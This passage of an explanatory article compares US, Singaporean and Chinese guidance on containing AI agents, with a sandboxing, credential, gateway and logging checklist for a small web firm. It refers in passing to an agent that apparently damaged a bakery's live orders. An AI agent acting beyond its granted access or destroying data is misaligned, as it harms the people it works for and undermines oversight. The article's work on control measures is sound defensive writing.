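| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | The organisation training or testing the agent | The same organisation, with executives involved in restarts after a pause | Evidence for investigating incidents | The organisation running the agent informs affected parties, government and the public |
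| Singapore | The deployer | The deployer, but not beyond the access of the person authorising the agent | The agent's actions, and who delegated what to it | The deployer and the people overseeing the agent |
| China | Standards, some of them mandatory | The basic principles name nobody | Signs of abnormal or non-compliant behaviour | The basic principles name nobody in particular |

### Following all of it at once

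Suppose the bakery's web firm wanted to satisfy all four. Its list might look like this:

1. Sort the agent's tasks by how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it. Fixing bugs on a copy of the website passes. Working on the server with the live orders does not.
2. Give the agent its own identity, with a credential that opens only the copy and expires when the job ends.
3. Send its network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only listed addresses.
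4. Use managed settings to keep the sandbox on, stop the agent if the sandbox fails, and require a person's approval for deletions.
5. Store the logs where the agent cannot change them.
6. Write down who answers for the agent, how to stop it and how outsiders can report a problem, then rehearse an incident.
7. Widen access only after the agent has worked well for a while. After an incident, check the containment before restarting.
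8. Check whether any mandatory standard applies to the customer's industry.

The first two steps alone would have saved the bakery's orders, because the agent would have had no access to them. They would take the firm perhaps an afternoon. The six agencies also recommend penetration tests, regular third-party reviews, and several independent monitoring systems that check one another, all of which are beyond the firm's reach. They advise organisations to fit these measures to their existing security arrangements, but they offer no shorter list for a firm with eight staff and no security team.

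The documents also conflict in places. The May guidance puts a human checkpoint on outgoing network traffic, so an agent that installs packages all day would produce the stream of prompts that IMDA warns about. The October practices point to a solution, which is to approve a list of addresses once and let the gateway enforce it. A person would then need to decide only about unfamiliar addresses, much as OpenAI's own staff do with Codex.

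Logging is harder to reconcile with data protection law. The six agencies want operators to record user prompts, the agent's memory and its internal reasoning. If the agent works on customer records, names and addresses will end up in those logs, and the firm will have a second store of personal data to protect under that law. The agencies acknowledge that agents' logs are large and repetitive, but they give no advice on keeping personal data out of them.

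### When nobody is the administrator

The advice from the six agencies, the October paper and IMDA is written for organisations, and it assumes that one person sets an agent's limits and another works within them. The freelancer on her client's server does both. If she decides that her agent never needs approval, she still follows the rule that operators, not agents, decide when approval is needed. She can also give the agent full access to the server and still follow Singapore's rule of thumb, because her client has given her that access and she may pass it on.

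An organisation that hires a contractor could follow the guidance on her behalf by issuing a credential with narrow permissions and asking contractors to declare their agents. Someone running an agent on the family laptop has no client, employer or security team to do this.

The most useful official advice for an amateur is in IMDA's pages on OpenClaw, which IMDA also wrote for organisations. OpenClaw's settings are permissive by default, and IMDA recommends keeping it off any main work or personal device that holds sensitive data. It also recommends giving the agent its own accounts and credentials, testing each restriction before relying on it by telling the agent to do something forbidden, and not leaving the agent unsupervised for long periods. A careful amateur could do all of this with an old laptop and a spare email account.

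Most people who run an agent at home will never read official guidance such as Singapore's framework, so the advice reaches them only if a vendor has built it into the product. For these users, any task that the six agencies assign jointly to "vendors and operators" will go undone unless the vendor does it. The agencies could close much of this gap by listing the defaults that a vendor should ship when its product has no administrator.
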